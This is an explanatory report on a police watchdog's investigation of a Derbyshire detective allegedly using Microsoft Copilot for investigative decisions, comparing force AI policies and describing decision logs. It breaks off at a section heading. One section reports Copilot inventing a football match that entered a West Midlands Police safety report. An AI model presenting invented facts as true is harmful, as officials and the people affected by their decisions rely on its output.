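# The police watchdog's investigation of a Derbyshire detective over AI use at work

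## What the detective is alleged to have done and what is known

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which oversees police complaints in England and Wales, began investigating a senior detective at Derbyshire Constabulary for possible gross misconduct. The detective is alleged to have used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and summarises text, to help make and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and to have entered sensitive case information into it. The details come mainly from a BBC report, which TechSpot relayed in *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

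The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, which sets out what is being investigated and how serious it could be. Gross misconduct is a breach of the Standards of Professional Behaviour (the statutory list of a police officer's duties) serious enough to justify dismissal. Receiving a notice does not mean that misconduct has been found, and no outcome had been reported as of early December 2026.

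A different Derbyshire officer is under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to create evidential material, meaning statements, summaries and other documents that form part of a criminal case. Some coverage conflates the two officers.

### The organisations and the software

Police forces handle most complaints about their own officers. The IOPC investigates the most serious cases, and it often learns of them through a referral, a formal report from a force. The IOPC then decides who will investigate. As well as establishing what a person did, it examines training, management support and organisational culture to help prevent a repeat. According to the IOPC's *About our investigations*, it can make recommendations on training, policy and supervision. The Derbyshire investigation could therefore produce advice on how forces introduce AI tools, whatever it concludes about the detective.

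The IOPC does not prosecute. If it finds signs of a crime, it refers the case to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales and decides whether the evidence is strong enough for court. TechSpot's account of the detective's case mentions no referral and no suspected crime. The CPS could also have an interest in the case if any of the detective's investigations at issue led to a charge, because prosecutors build their cases on what detectives give them.

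Derbyshire Constabulary polices the county of Derbyshire, including the city of Derby. In *A report into the effectiveness of integrity arrangements in Derbyshire Constabulary*, the national police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined how the force vets its staff, upholds professional standards and tackles potential corruption. It graded all three "adequate", the middle of its five grades. The grades cover the force's general arrangements, so they provide very little evidence about how an individual officer used a piece of software.

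Copilot is generative AI, which produces new text or images from patterns learned in training and from what the user supplies. An officer can type a request, with or without notes, and get a draft, a summary or an answer. Microsoft sells some versions that work mainly from what the user types and from the web, and others that can also search an organisation's emails and documents. Forces can get Copilot through a national agreement for Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Word and Outlook, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). The College is the professional body for policing in England and Wales.

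### Chronology

The dates below for the detective's case come from TechSpot, which took them from the BBC, except for the date of the IOPC's public statement. For the other officer, the OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, gives the date of the first reports. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) reports a suspension and credits the Financial Times.

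| Date | Event | Whose case |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Derbyshire Constabulary approves Copilot for its officers, with conditions. The period under investigation starts. | The detective |
| 12 June 2026 | First reports appear of a criminal investigation into the alleged creation of evidential material with AI. | The other officer |
| 23 June 2026 | The force voluntarily refers the detective to the IOPC after an internal review of the detective's AI use. | The detective |
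| August 2026 | The IOPC begins its investigation. | The detective |
| 13 October 2026 | The Financial Times reports a suspension. | The other officer |
| 22 October 2026 | The IOPC makes a public statement. | The detective |

The investigators are looking at the detective's use of Copilot between May 2025, when the force approved it for some tasks, and June 2026, when the case was referred. Derbyshire officers therefore had permission to use Copilot for those tasks during the period of the alleged conduct. The dispute is likely to be over how the detective used it, since simply opening the program was within the rules, assuming it was the version the force had approved. The dates are the limits of the inquiry, and the detective may not have used Copilot throughout those 13 months or so.

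The first reports about the other officer and the referral of the detective were only 11 days apart. Any connection between them is a guess, though a force that suspected one misuse of AI would have had good reason to look for others. TechSpot's account does not cover when the internal review began or what prompted it.

News of the IOPC's investigation seems to have come out well before October. An automated news digest had listed a Daily News story titled *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* by 10 August. If the digest is right, the investigation began in the first days of August at the latest.

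Little has emerged since the IOPC's statement. On 12 November Thomas Drohan, an executive at the vendor Clue Software, used the Derbyshire case as the starting point for a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, but it adds no new facts about the detective. Drohan argues that trouble begins when staff use a tool their employer never approved. This fits the detective's case badly, because Derbyshire had approved Copilot more than a year before the referral.

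### The allegations

There are four allegations, and they need different evidence.

The first allegation is that the detective used Copilot to formulate policy decisions. In detective work, "policy" means the main choices about how to run an investigation, such as which lines of enquiry to pursue or when to make an arrest. "Formulate" could mean that the detective asked Copilot what to do, or that the detective had already decided and wanted help wording the decision. Most people would see asking Copilot what to do as far more serious, and it is not clear from the published wording which the IOPC has in mind.

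The second allegation is that the detective used Copilot to assess and manage risk. In a criminal investigation, risk usually means danger to people, such as a victim whose attacker is still free, a witness who might face threats, or a suspect who might self-harm. Assessing risk means judging how likely and how serious the harm would be, and managing it means deciding what to do about it. It is unclear what kind of risk this allegation involves. Mistakes in handling risk can hurt someone long before a case gets to court, which may be why this allegation is separate from the one about policy decisions.

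Third, the detective allegedly used Copilot to justify decisions. The concern here is the reasons given for a decision. An officer could make a sound decision alone and still ask Copilot to supply the reasons afterwards. To test this allegation, investigators would need to know what the detective was thinking before Copilot produced any text, which is hard to reconstruct months later.

The last allegation is that the detective entered sensitive operational and personal information from cases into Copilot, although the force's approval barred officers from doing so. This allegation depends on what the detective typed or pasted, regardless of whether the resulting decisions were good or bad.

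The four allegations probably overlap in practice. It is hard to get useful advice about the risk to a particular witness without describing the witness, so evidence for the second allegation could easily also be evidence for the fourth. But an officer could ask a question in general terms, with no names, places or dates, and get a general answer.

TechSpot contrasts the alleged conduct with asking Copilot to check spelling and grammar, and compares it with Draft One, an Axon product that some American police departments use to turn body-camera audio into draft reports. The comparison with Draft One is limited because an officer can check a draft report against the recording, but can check a decision about risk or strategy only against the facts of the case and their own judgement.

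TechSpot's headline says the detective allegedly used Copilot "to make decisions", while the article says "to help make decisions". The headline suggests that the detective let the software decide, but the article's wording could also describe a detective who consulted Copilot and then decided.

### What is confirmed, reported and unknown

TechSpot's only quotation from the IOPC comes from Emily Barry, its director of engagement, who said, "These are serious allegations and it's right they are investigated thoroughly and independently." "Serious" describes what the conduct would amount to if investigators proved it, and Barry takes no position on whether the allegations are true.

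The BBC was TechSpot's source for the four allegations, the dates of the referral and the investigation, the period under examination and the notice to the officer. These details are specific and consistent with one another, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that they accurately describe what the IOPC is investigating.

Two further details, both from Daily News, are unconfirmed. It gives the detective's rank as detective chief inspector and describes the alleged conduct as using AI to maintain "case decision records", the documents in which senior investigators set out the reasons for their actions. Both details would fit the allegations well, but they come from a machine-written summary of a report that has not been found. The summary is also imprecise elsewhere. It presents the use of AI as a fact rather than an allegation, and refers to "unauthorized use of AI" without mentioning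 that the force had approved Copilot.

A good deal remains unknown:

- Which investigations the allegations concern, how many there were, and whether any of them ended in a charge or a conviction. Without this, victims and defendants cannot tell whether the matter affects them.
- Which version of Copilot the detective allegedly used, and whether it was the one that the force had approved. The answer bears on where any case information went.
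- What the detective asked and what Copilot produced. A request to shorten a paragraph and a request to choose between two suspects would both count as "use".
- Whether any decision was wrong, or would have been different without Copilot. TechSpot reports no claim that anyone came to harm.
- What the detective says. An innocent explanation may exist, and so may an admission.
- Whether the detective is still at work, on restricted duties or suspended. The suspension in the Financial Times report is the other officer's.
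- What training the detective had. The College of Policing announced its national Copilot course on 25 August 2026, two months after the period under investigation ended. Derbyshire may have offered something of its own before then.

### Two officers and two investigations

The two Derbyshire cases are easy to confuse because both involve AI and the same force, and they became public within months of each other. On 22 October, the day of the IOPC's statement about the detective, Cedar News published a story only about the other officer. Anyone who found it while looking for the IOPC's announcement could reasonably have concluded that the detective was suspected of a crime.

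Job titles do little to distinguish the two officers. In June, Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) noted that the force had not disclosed the other officer's role. By late August, the same trade publication's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) called that officer "a Derbyshire detective", so from then on the description could refer to either person.

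The alleged conduct and the grounds for investigation are the surest way to tell the cases apart. Reports of an IOPC investigation for gross misconduct over decisions, risk and case data concern the detective, while reports of suspected perverting the course of justice or of AI-made evidential material concern the other officer.

The CPS has said that it is "engaging with" defence teams and courts that the other officer's alleged conduct may have affected, as Murphy-Johns reported for the Press Association in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (2026). That statement dates from 13 June at the latest, ten days before the force referred the detective, and is not evidence that the CPS is reviewing anything the detective worked on.

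The Court of Appeal's September 2026 judgment in *R v Gibson* is another possible source of confusion because it also involves a police officer and Copilot. Dolan and Hill explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (2026) that the officer in that case used Copilot to write a victim's statement for a sentencing hearing. None of the allegations against the Derbyshire detective is about a victim's statement, and the judgment should not be read as a ruling on the detective's conduct.

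## What police officers may and may not do with Copilot

No single national rulebook lists what a police officer in England and Wales may type into Copilot. Police leaders have agreed broad principles for every force, the College of Policing has added guidance and training, and each force writes its own policy. An officer who wants to know about a particular task mostly has to check their own force's policy.

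Those policies differ a good deal. An officer in Kent may give Copilot a set of witness statements and ask for a timeline, but doing so in Derbyshire would have broken the force's rules as they were reported.

### National principles and guidance

The broadest rules are in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*. The Council brings together the heads of the UK's police forces, and all its members endorsed the covenant on 28 September 2023. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give its principles "due regard", so it applies to detectives as well as software teams. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, police use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Chief constables and police and crime commissioners (the elected officials who oversee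 forces) must make sure it is.

"Due regard" is a fairly weak duty. Officers have to take the principles into account, but the principles are too general to settle whether an officer may summarise a statement with Copilot. They could still matter in a misconduct case. For example, a detective who had Copilot write the reasons for a decision and did not disclose it would struggle to call that transparent. Nobody has reported whether the Derbyshire detective recorded any of the alleged AI use.

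The Council added an AI playbook in 2025. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) directs readers to the playbook, the covenant and a checklist for responsible AI. The College wrote this guidance for project leads who choose and test AI systems, not so much for a detective who already has Copilot on a work laptop. The guidance introduced no new obligations.

The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI*, national guidance published on 17 June 2025, about a month into the period under investigation, summarises the College's ethical standards for police use of data. A human should make the final decision, "advised by AI" and aware of the technology's risks and limits. If the Derbyshire detective consulted Copilot and then reached an independent decision, that alone would not have broken this principle, but adopting Copilot's answer without thinking it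 through probably would have.

In the same guidance, the College suggests that a force with little experience of AI might begin with tasks such as redacting documents, producing simple summaries of complex data and searching case files. It meant using tools that the force had chosen and assessed for the purpose, so these examples do not give officers permission to paste case files into any available assistant.

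Each force, rather than any of these national bodies, decides how it uses AI, so forces can set different rules for the same product. According to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), individual chief officers are responsible for when and how their forces use AI. The College of Policing's *Governance* recommends independent scrutiny but treats it as advice, and leaves the final decision on deployment to the chief constable.

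### Derbyshire's terms beside those of other forces

Derbyshire Constabulary approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising, according to BBC reports relayed by TechSpot. The force barred officers from entering personal, operational or sensitive material. The full rules do not seem to be public and may well contain more.

The reported terms allow a detective to use Copilot only for a narrow range of material. Nearly everything a detective writes about a case contains a name, an address, an allegation or a plan, and the ban covers all of those. Detectives can still use Copilot for material like national guidance, training notes and general correspondence. An officer could remove the names from a case report before asking Copilot to improve it, but the text might still count as operational.

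Only the allegation about entering case information matches a reported ban. The reported terms do not mention policy decisions, risk or the reasons for decisions. If the full approval does not cover these either, the IOPC will have to judge the allegations about them against something more general, such as the covenant or the Standards of Professional Behaviour, which would be harder than applying a specific rule.

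Two published policies show how other forces have handled the same problems. Kent Police (2026) introduced a procedure specifically for Copilot on 20 January. *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (Surrey Police and Sussex Police, 2026) covers AI in general and has a section on chatbots and similar tools; the version cited is dated 26 February. Neither policy applies in Derbyshire, and both date from late in the period under investigation.

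Police forces disagree most sharply about what data staff may enter into Copilot. Kent Police tells staff that what they type stays inside the force's secure systems, and several of the tasks it permits would be impossible without case material. Surrey Police and Sussex Police warn that information entered into tools like Copilot is not confidential and could become public. They bar staff from entering personal, operational or sensitive police data unless staff first consult the information management team, assess the data protection risks and get sign-off from the person responsible for the risk. Differences between versions of Copilot may explain some of the disagreement. Derbyshire's reported ban covers almost the same three categories of data as the Surrey and Sussex rules, but the reports mention no way for officers there to get an exception.

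Kent Police has the strictest rules on documents for court. Its staff must not use Copilot to create or enhance anything in the "evidential chain", including almost all of the MG series, the standard forms that make up a prosecution file. They may not even use it to improve the wording of an MG11, the witness statement form. Surrey Police and Sussex Police restrict its use for a wider range of documents, any that "may enter the Criminal Justice system", but allow exceptions after consultation and sign-off. The reported details of Derbyshire's terms do not specifically address court documents.

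The forces' rules on decisions, which matter most for the detective's case, also differ. Surrey Police and Sussex Police forbid staff to use these tools "to support operational decision making" without the same kind of sign-off, because the answers can be plausible but wrong. The word "support" is broad and would seem to cover an officer who asks for advice and then decides alone. Kent Police has no general rule on decisions. It lets officers use Copilot to analyse evidence or intelligence for patterns and possible lines of enquiry, as long as they check the results and keep any relevant material for disclosure (the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that could help it). Choosing lines of enquiry is part of what detectives mean by "policy", so a Kent detective could openly do something close to one of the things the Derbyshire detective is alleged to have done.

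Both policies make the user responsible for accuracy. Kent Police requires staff to check all Copilot material before they use, share or store it, and warns that misuse could lead to disciplinary or legal action. Surrey Police and Sussex Police require staff to work through a decision flowchart before using a language model. Kent Police also used Copilot, alongside human reviewers, to review the force's Copilot procedure, which suggests how ordinary the software had become in police administration by early 2026.

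### Five everyday tasks

The table applies these policies to five things a detective might want to do. The Derbyshire column relies only on the reported terms of the approval, so the full terms could change some of the answers.

| Task | Derbyshire | Kent | Surrey and Sussex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the wording of an internal report that contains no case details | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, after using the flowchart |
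| Summarising national guidance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, after using the flowchart |
| Summarising a witness statement | Forbidden, because of the personal information in it | Allowed for a briefing, forbidden for the case file | Forbidden without sign-off |
| Writing or improving a witness statement | Forbidden in practice, for the same reason | Forbidden | Forbidden without sign-off |
| Drafting the reasons for a bail decision | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden without sign-off |

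Whether an officer may use Copilot for a task can depend on small details. In Derbyshire, an officer may use it to tidy a report unless the report names a suspect. Kent's rules would allow that even with a suspect's name in the report, but not if the report were one of the MG forms.

Both a permission and a ban can apply to summarising a witness statement. Derbyshire allowed summarising, and an officer might naturally want a long statement summarised. But the officer would have to give Copilot the statement, including the witness's account and probably the names of several other people. An officer who remembered only the permission could break the rules while doing something that sounded approved.

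The rules are harder to apply to bail. Police can release a suspect on bail while an investigation continues, sometimes with conditions such as staying away from a witness, and an officer has to record why. An officer who described the suspect and the witness to Copilot would break Derbyshire's ban on personal information. But the officer could leave out every personal detail and ask Copilot how to explain why a no-contact condition is necessary. The force allowed officers to draft reports with Copilot, but it is not clear whether the reasons for a bail decision count as a report.

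Kent's procedure also leaves the matter unclear, because its table of examples has no entry for bail or for decision logs, where investigators record their main decisions and reasons. Bail reasons might never form part of the evidence against the suspect, in which case the ban on evidential material would not cover them. Magistrates could still see them if the suspect challenged the conditions. Surrey Police and Sussex Police avoid this problem because their rule covers operational decisions, whatever kind of document records them.

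### The College's rule on evidence

The clearest national rule came after the detective's alleged conduct. In Copilot training announced on 25 August 2026, the College of Policing told officers that Copilot "must not be used to create, review, edit or generate" material in the evidential process unless the relevant governance arrangements specifically approve it. The course, which takes about ten minutes and has the slogan "Use. Check. Own.", also teaches officers that they remain accountable for anything Copilot generates and that AI can support decisions but does not replace professional judgement.

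The College announced the rule after the period under investigation had ended and does not appear to have published it in any earlier form, so it would be unfair to judge the detective's alleged conduct by that rule. The Court of Appeal's warning in *R v Gibson*, which Dolan and Hill date to 22 September 2026, came even later.

The idea behind the College's rule is older, though. Kent Police already barred Copilot from the evidential chain in January 2026, saying it was following CPS guidance. So at least one force understood the CPS's position five months before Derbyshire referred the detective. If Derbyshire had received the same guidance and passed it on, the detective may have known about it, but no report so far shows that the force did so or that the detective knew.

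The rule also might not fit the detective's case even if the dates matched. A detective's decision about which suspect to arrest first is less clearly part of the evidential process than a witness statement is. The College's wording fits the allegation against the other Derbyshire officer much more closely.

The College bars officers from using Copilot even to "review" evidential material without specific approval, but Kent Police lets its officers use it to review witness statements when building a timeline for a briefing. The two rules may be compatible if Kent's own procedure counts as specific approval. Otherwise, Kent's officers have had conflicting instructions since August.

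### The football match that never happened

The best-known failure of Copilot in British policing involved a police report about a football match, rather than evidence or confidential data. In November 2025 Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, hosted Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. Before the match, West Midlands Police prepared the report for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of public events. The group cited safety concerns based on the report, and Maccabi's supporters were not allowed to travel to the game.

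The report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham. There had been no such match. Copilot had produced a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, and it had gone into a document that a public body relied on. (Police Professional describes the invented fixture as one between Maccabi and Villa, but the version with West Ham comes from coverage of the official review and is more likely to be right.)

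The Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who heads the police inspectorate, reviewed the case and found that the hallucination had helped the police justify the ban, Rebecca Henrys reported for the radio station LBC. The review also found eight inaccuracies in the police report, and that the force had overstated the part Maccabi supporters played in disorder in Amsterdam in 2024. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, retired two days after the review came out. His acting replacement, Scott Green, apologised in January 2026 for the failings it had identified.

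The invented match is the only error that the coverage attributes to Copilot, and it does not by itself explain the ban or the end of Guildford's career. Overstating the supporters' role in Amsterdam was also a serious fault, and a force can make that kind of mistake without software. Still, the invented match showed that a false statement from Copilot could get through a police force's checks and into advice about a high-profile event.

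Rules about what officers type into Copilot would not have prevented the West Midlands error. Football fixtures are public information, so an officer could have followed Derbyshire's reported ban on sensitive data and still received the false match. Kent's procedure might not have prevented it either. Kent Police lets officers use Copilot to turn intelligence into briefings if they check the result, which is close to what seems to have happened in the West Midlands. That procedure works only if somebody does the check. Looking up an old fixture takes about a minute, but evidently nobody did it in time, or nobody did it properly.

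Surrey Police and Sussex Police would have required sign-off before staff used Copilot for advice on a football ban, at least if such advice counts as supporting an operational decision. But sign-off for Copilot's general use does not guarantee that anyone will check a particular sentence.

### PoliceAI's pause and its own case-file tool

By June 2026 the concern had spread from Copilot to other commercial AI products. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported on 8 June that several forces had begun using such products for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, had stepped in to stop some of these projects and said, "We need to slow it down a bit."

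Reports differ on how broad the pause was. IBTimes UK begins by describing an order to forces across England and Wales, but the details it gives are about interventions in some cases. The narrower version is more plausible because, under the government's factsheet, chief officers remain responsible for deciding whether to use an AI tool, while PoliceAI supplies evidence and support. Murray could put a lot of pressure on a chief constable, but PoliceAI probably did not have the power to order all 43 forces to stop.

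It is also unclear how far the pause applied to Copilot. Murray sounded fairly relaxed about the software, saying, "All forces have got a good policy on the use of Copilot." He added that every force would tell its officers to check whatever it produced. He may be right about checking, but Kent's published policy and the one for Surrey and Sussex differ so much on confidential data and on decisions that they can't both be good guides to the same software, unless the forces were using very different versions of it.

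The government's plans suggest that the national rules were unfinished. Its factsheet of 9 June 2026 listed a "full exploration" of Copilot's capabilities, along with suitable governance and safeguards, among PoliceAI's tasks for its first year. Derbyshire had approved Copilot 13 months earlier, so during almost the whole period under investigation, Derbyshire and other forces were working out the rules largely for themselves.

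PoliceAI is developing an AI tool to prepare and quality-check case files of evidence, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), which announced the centre's formal launch on 10 June. Pilots were due to begin in 2026, with a national rollout in 2027. The tool is meant to save officers time and help prosecutors make charging decisions sooner.

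PoliceAI told forces to stop using AI on court documents in the same week that it promoted its own AI tool for case files. The two positions sit somewhat awkwardly together, but they are consistent if Murray objects to untested software. The College's rule likewise allows Copilot in the evidential process with specific approval. By the end of 2027, an officer may be able to prepare part of a case file with PoliceAI's tool but still be forbidden to do the same work in Copilot. Forces will have to explain that distinction clearly, because the two programs may look much alike to a busy officer.

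### Time, money and the missing error rate

The case for using AI in policing starts with paperwork. Officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that the CPS later decided should go no further, according to an estimate in the government announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The government expects PoliceAI to free up 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028, which it equates to 3,000 extra officers.

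If PoliceAI saves anywhere near the forecast 6 million hours a year, it will be cheap. The government has given it £75 million over three years, or about £4 for each hour saved. The real cost would be higher, because forces also have to pay for licences, training and the time officers spend checking. The 532,000 hours spent on abandoned cases equal only about 9 per cent of the forecast, so most of the saving would have to come from other work. AI could speed up the paperwork on a weak case, but dropping the case earlier would save more time.

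Faster case files could also mean that victims wait less for a charging decision, and software that sorts images of child abuse can spare officers from looking at so many of them. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists further possible uses, including transcribing and translating interviews, sorting intelligence by priority, producing summaries to support charging decisions, and generating witness statements, which Kent Police forbids outright.

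Bisknell (2026), in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*, reported on 10 September that Derbyshire's police and crime commissioner saw AI as a danger but believed the county's cash-strapped force had "no choice" but to use it to meet demand. By then both Derbyshire officers were under investigation. The commissioner may be right that the force cannot manage without AI, but that does not show it should use AI for bail decisions or witness statements. A force that is short of time is also likely to lack the time to check what the AI produces.

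The need for checking is the strongest reason to doubt the promised time savings. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argued in Police Professional that reading an AI-written document and finding it reasonable is not the same safeguard as comparing it with the original evidence. If Copilot saves an officer an hour of writing but checking takes 40 minutes, the force gains 20 minutes. Thorne thinks this checking time may be necessary in criminal justice. It is unclear whether the government's figure of 6 million hours allows for it.

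How much checking a tool needs depends on how often it is wrong. Murray has said that AI in the criminal justice system must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", the phrase used in criminal trials for how sure a jury must be of a defendant's guilt. That standard does not specify how many errors a document may contain, and no national police body appears to have published an acceptable error rate.

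The number matters because small error rates add up. Suppose a tool gets 1 per cent of its factual statements wrong and writes a case summary containing 50 such statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that the summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Both tools are at least 99 per cent accurate, but a prosecutor would have good reason to treat them very differently.

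An overall error rate would not be enough either, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong name in a summary could send officers to the wrong address, while a wrong date may do no harm. Omissions are also harder to notice than invented facts. An officer who checks every sentence against the evidence will catch an invented fact, but may not notice that the summary has left out a witness who supports the suspect's account.

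Work on testing has started, but it was still at an early stage at the time of the alleged conduct. In November 2025, six months after Derbyshire's officers got Copilot, the research project PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a day-and-a-half workshop on how to evaluate language models for policing. According to PROBabLE Futures' *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, they wanted to gather what they needed to write practical guidance for forces.

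The government has also promised a public register of the AI tools that forces use, and the National Police Chiefs' Council expected a first version in autumn 2026. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, entries will cover what each tool does, why the police use it, its risks and how forces reduce them. Forces could provide all of this without giving an error rate.

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that nobody publishes an error rate for police officers either. Tired people leave things out of summaries and copy dates incorrectly, so an imperfect tool could still improve case files if it made fewer mistakes than they do. To compare the two, researchers would need to give officers and software the same case material and count the errors and omissions each made.

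## How detectives record decisions and who relies on the record

In a serious investigation, the lead detective records the main decisions and the reasons for them in a decision log, also called a policy file or policy book. Except for the allegation about entering case information, all the allegations against the Derbyshire detective concern things that belong in such a log. If the unconfirmed Daily News summary is right, the allegations include using AI on the log itself.

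### What counts as a policy decision

Policy decisions differ from the actions that follow from them. Deciding to treat a missing woman's husband as a suspect is policy, while sending two officers to search his garage is an action. Butler makes the same distinction in *SIO Defendable Decisions*, a short guide for senior investigating officers (the detectives who lead major cases), and adds that few investigations need a policy entry for every decision.

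Many policy decisions are about what not to investigate. A detective investigating a series of burglaries might decide to trace a van that witnesses saw near four of the houses, but not to collect footage from every shop on the main road because it would take a week to watch. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *The Recording of Investigative Policy Decisions and Maintenance of Investigative Policy Logs* (2024) treats recording the reasons for not pursuing a line of enquiry as just as critical as recording the lines pursued. If the van turns out to be irrelevant, others will want to know why the detective didn't collect the footage.

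One policy decision is when to arrest a suspect. An early arrest may protect a victim and stop the suspect destroying evidence, but it limits how long the police have to question the suspect and may alert accomplices. Other policy decisions concern people at risk, such as whether a threatened witness needs an alarm or a new address, or how to look after a suspect who may be suicidal.

According to the College of Policing's *Managing effective investigations* (2013), officers usually record decisions about common crimes in the crime report and keep policy files or key decision logs for serious or complex cases. Surrey Police and Sussex Police require a policy file for crimes including homicide, life-threatening assault and organised crime, and for any investigation with a significant threat of harm to a person.

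### The National Decision Model

The College expects everyone in policing to use the same method for making decisions, whether they have months or seconds. The College of Policing's *National decision model* (2013), which it updated in January 2024, has six elements:

1. Ethics. Officers ask whether what they are considering fits the police Code of Ethics and whether they could explain it to the public. This element sits at the centre of the model and applies throughout.
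2. Information. They work out what is happening, what they know, what they don't know and what else they need to find out.
3. Assessment. They judge how likely harm is, how serious it would be and whether that level of risk is acceptable. They also decide what they are trying to achieve and whether they need to act at once.
4. Powers and policy. They check which laws, police powers, national guidance and force rules apply.
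5. Options. They compare the possible courses of action, looking for the one with the lowest risk of harm, and plan for things going wrong.
6. Action and review. They act, record what they did and why if appropriate, and watch what happens. If the situation continues, they go through the model again.

Under the fourth element, officers may reasonably act outside policy if they have a good rationale, an exception that could matter in the Derbyshire case. A detective who had knowingly broken the force's rules on Copilot could try to rely on it, but would need to show they had a reason at the time. The exception covers only policy, so it would not excuse a breach of data protection law.

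Butler thinks the model serves general policing well but is limited in complex criminal investigations, where a lead detective must weigh many considerations specific to the case. After a decision, supervisors and people conducting formal inquiries can still use the model's six headings to ask what information an officer had, what options they considered and whether the choice was reasonable.

### What a log entry contains

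The College of Policing says investigators must keep an auditable record of their decisions, their reasons and, where relevant, the outcome. Butler suggests recording at least a clear decision, the name of the person who made it, a rationale and a time stamp that will withstand scrutiny. A full entry also covers the facts known at the time, the options the detective rejected and any later review.

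Detectives record the facts known at the time to guard against hindsight. Butler describes the aim as "putting a future person in your shoes". A decision to release a suspect looks very different once the suspect has hurt someone, so archived Home Office guidance, *Case decision logs* (2013), requires investigators to justify each decision in light of the information available when they made it.

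Real entries can be short. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Policy File Report* reproduces one from a military police investigation in 2014. The entry has a reference number, date, time and title, followed by the decision (to have a forensic strategy drawn up) and, under a separate heading, the reason.

Butler reports that there is no national standard for recording decisions, and that detectives use Word documents, emails to themselves, incident management systems, or pen and paper. Surrey Police and Sussex Police generally want entries made on a system that stamps the date and time and then locks the text, because anyone could alter an editable file later. Locking an entry proves that nobody has changed it since, but not who composed it or whether the reasons came before the decision. It is not known which system the Derbyshire detective used.

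### An example: bail or custody

The following case is invented. Paul Dyer arrives at a police station at 20:05 on a Tuesday, under arrest on suspicion of assaulting his former partner, Karen Holt, at her flat. By Wednesday afternoon Detective Sergeant Cole, who leads the investigation, has to decide whether to seek more time to hold him or propose bail.

Before charge, police can hold a suspect to secure evidence or to question him, but not simply because he may be dangerous. The limit is normally 24 hours. A superintendent can extend it to 36 hours for more serious offences, and magistrates can allow longer. A custody officer, who is independent of the investigation, makes the formal decision on bail, so Cole's log records what she proposes and why.

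Cole knows the following:

- Holt has a broken tooth and a bruised cheek. She told police that Dyer punched her and threatened to come back if she reported it.
- She had first told the ambulance crew that she fell, which is also Dyer's account.
- A neighbour heard shouting but saw nothing.
- Police went to the flat twice in the previous eight months. Neither visit led to a charge.
- Dyer had a key to the flat. His brother, who lives 12 miles away, will take him in.
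- Dyer told the custody nurse that he considered suicide last year but has no such thoughts now.
- A doorbell camera opposite may have recorded him leaving. Its owner is away until Thursday evening.
- A CPS prosecutor has advised that there is not yet enough evidence for a charge.

The College of Policing suggests weighing the likelihood of harm against its impact. The greatest risk is that Dyer attacks Holt again. Given the threat and the earlier visits, this is likely if he goes free without restrictions, and the harm could be grave. Changing the lock and sending him to his brother's would make an attack less likely but not rule it out. Dyer might also harm himself. This seems less likely, but an arrest can quickly change a person's state of mind, and he could die.

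A sound entry might read:

| Part of the entry | What Cole writes |
|---|---|
| Time and author | Entry 7, Wednesday, 16:20. DS Cole, officer in charge. |
| Known | Holt alleges a punch and a threat. She first told the ambulance crew she fell. Two earlier police visits. The prosecutor says we cannot charge yet. |
| Not known | What the doorbell camera recorded. Whether Dyer will keep to conditions; he has never been on bail. |
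| Risk | To Holt: further violence, likely without restrictions, possibly very serious. To Dyer: self-harm, less likely, possibly fatal. |
| Options | (a) Seek an extension of detention. (b) Bail with conditions. (c) Release without conditions. |
| Decision | (b). I am asking the custody officer to require Dyer to live at his brother's, have no contact with Holt and stay out of her street. |
| Reasons | Against (a): the footage is the only evidence outstanding, and we can collect it without Dyer in custody. Against (c): the threat and the earlier visits. Holt told me at 15:30 that she wants to stay at home and would feel safe with a new lock and Dyer kept away. The locksmith finished at 16:00. Conditions may not stop a determined attack. I accept that risk because I have no proper ground to hold him longer. |
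| Further protection | I have asked the domestic abuse team to consider a civil protection order. Dyer's brother will stay with him tonight, and I will phone Dyer at 10:00 tomorrow. |
| Review | Thursday, 20:00, with the footage, or at once if Holt reports contact or Dyer leaves his brother's. |

Another person could check nearly every reason in this entry by reading the nurse's notes or the locksmith's invoice, or by calling the brother. Cole also includes a fact that weakens the case against Dyer and admits that her plan might fail. She could still be wrong, and a supervisor might ask whether Holt should stay at an address Dyer knows, but the entry would at least show that Cole had asked Holt about it.

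### Who reads the log

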